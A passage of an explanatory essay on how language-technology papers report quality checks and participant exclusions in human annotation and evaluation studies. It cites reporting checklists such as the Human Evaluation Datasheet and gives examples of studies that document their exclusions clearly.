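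Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. Papers that used people to evaluate a model, where decoys would be most useful, gave less information about quality control than papers that used people to build a dataset. The main conferences in the field introduced a checklist for responsible research in 2022. Reporting was already improving before then and improved more slowly afterwards, so another checklist may not be enough unless reviewers enforce it.

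The existing forms are still a good start. Ramírez and colleagues' checklist has separate entries for excluded participants and discarded data. It also covers how researchers chose their gold questions, how often these appeared and what score a worker needed, but has no entry for how workers did on them. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) includes questions about whether researchers registered the experiment and whether they excluded evaluators who failed quality checks. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) is a newer version with a tool for filling it in. Registering the exclusion rule in advance is the most convincing way to show when the researchers fixed it.

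Several recent studies report their exclusions well in little space. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) accounts for every missing response. Of 136 people, 17 didn't consent to the use of their data and 26 failed at least five of eight check questions, which left 93. The check questions are in an online appendix. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* gives its cut-off as two failures out of three checks in a set of 30 posts. It also reports that the exclusions left some posts with too few ratings, so the researchers kept only posts that still had at least four from each of two groups of annotators.

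In *CWF* (2026), a study of popular science writing, the researchers applied their exclusion rules before looking at which system had written each text, so they couldn't have favoured one. They then repeated the analysis without two of the rules, which excluded responses for implausible speed and for inconsistent answers. No system's overall score moved by more than 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the top three stayed in the same order.
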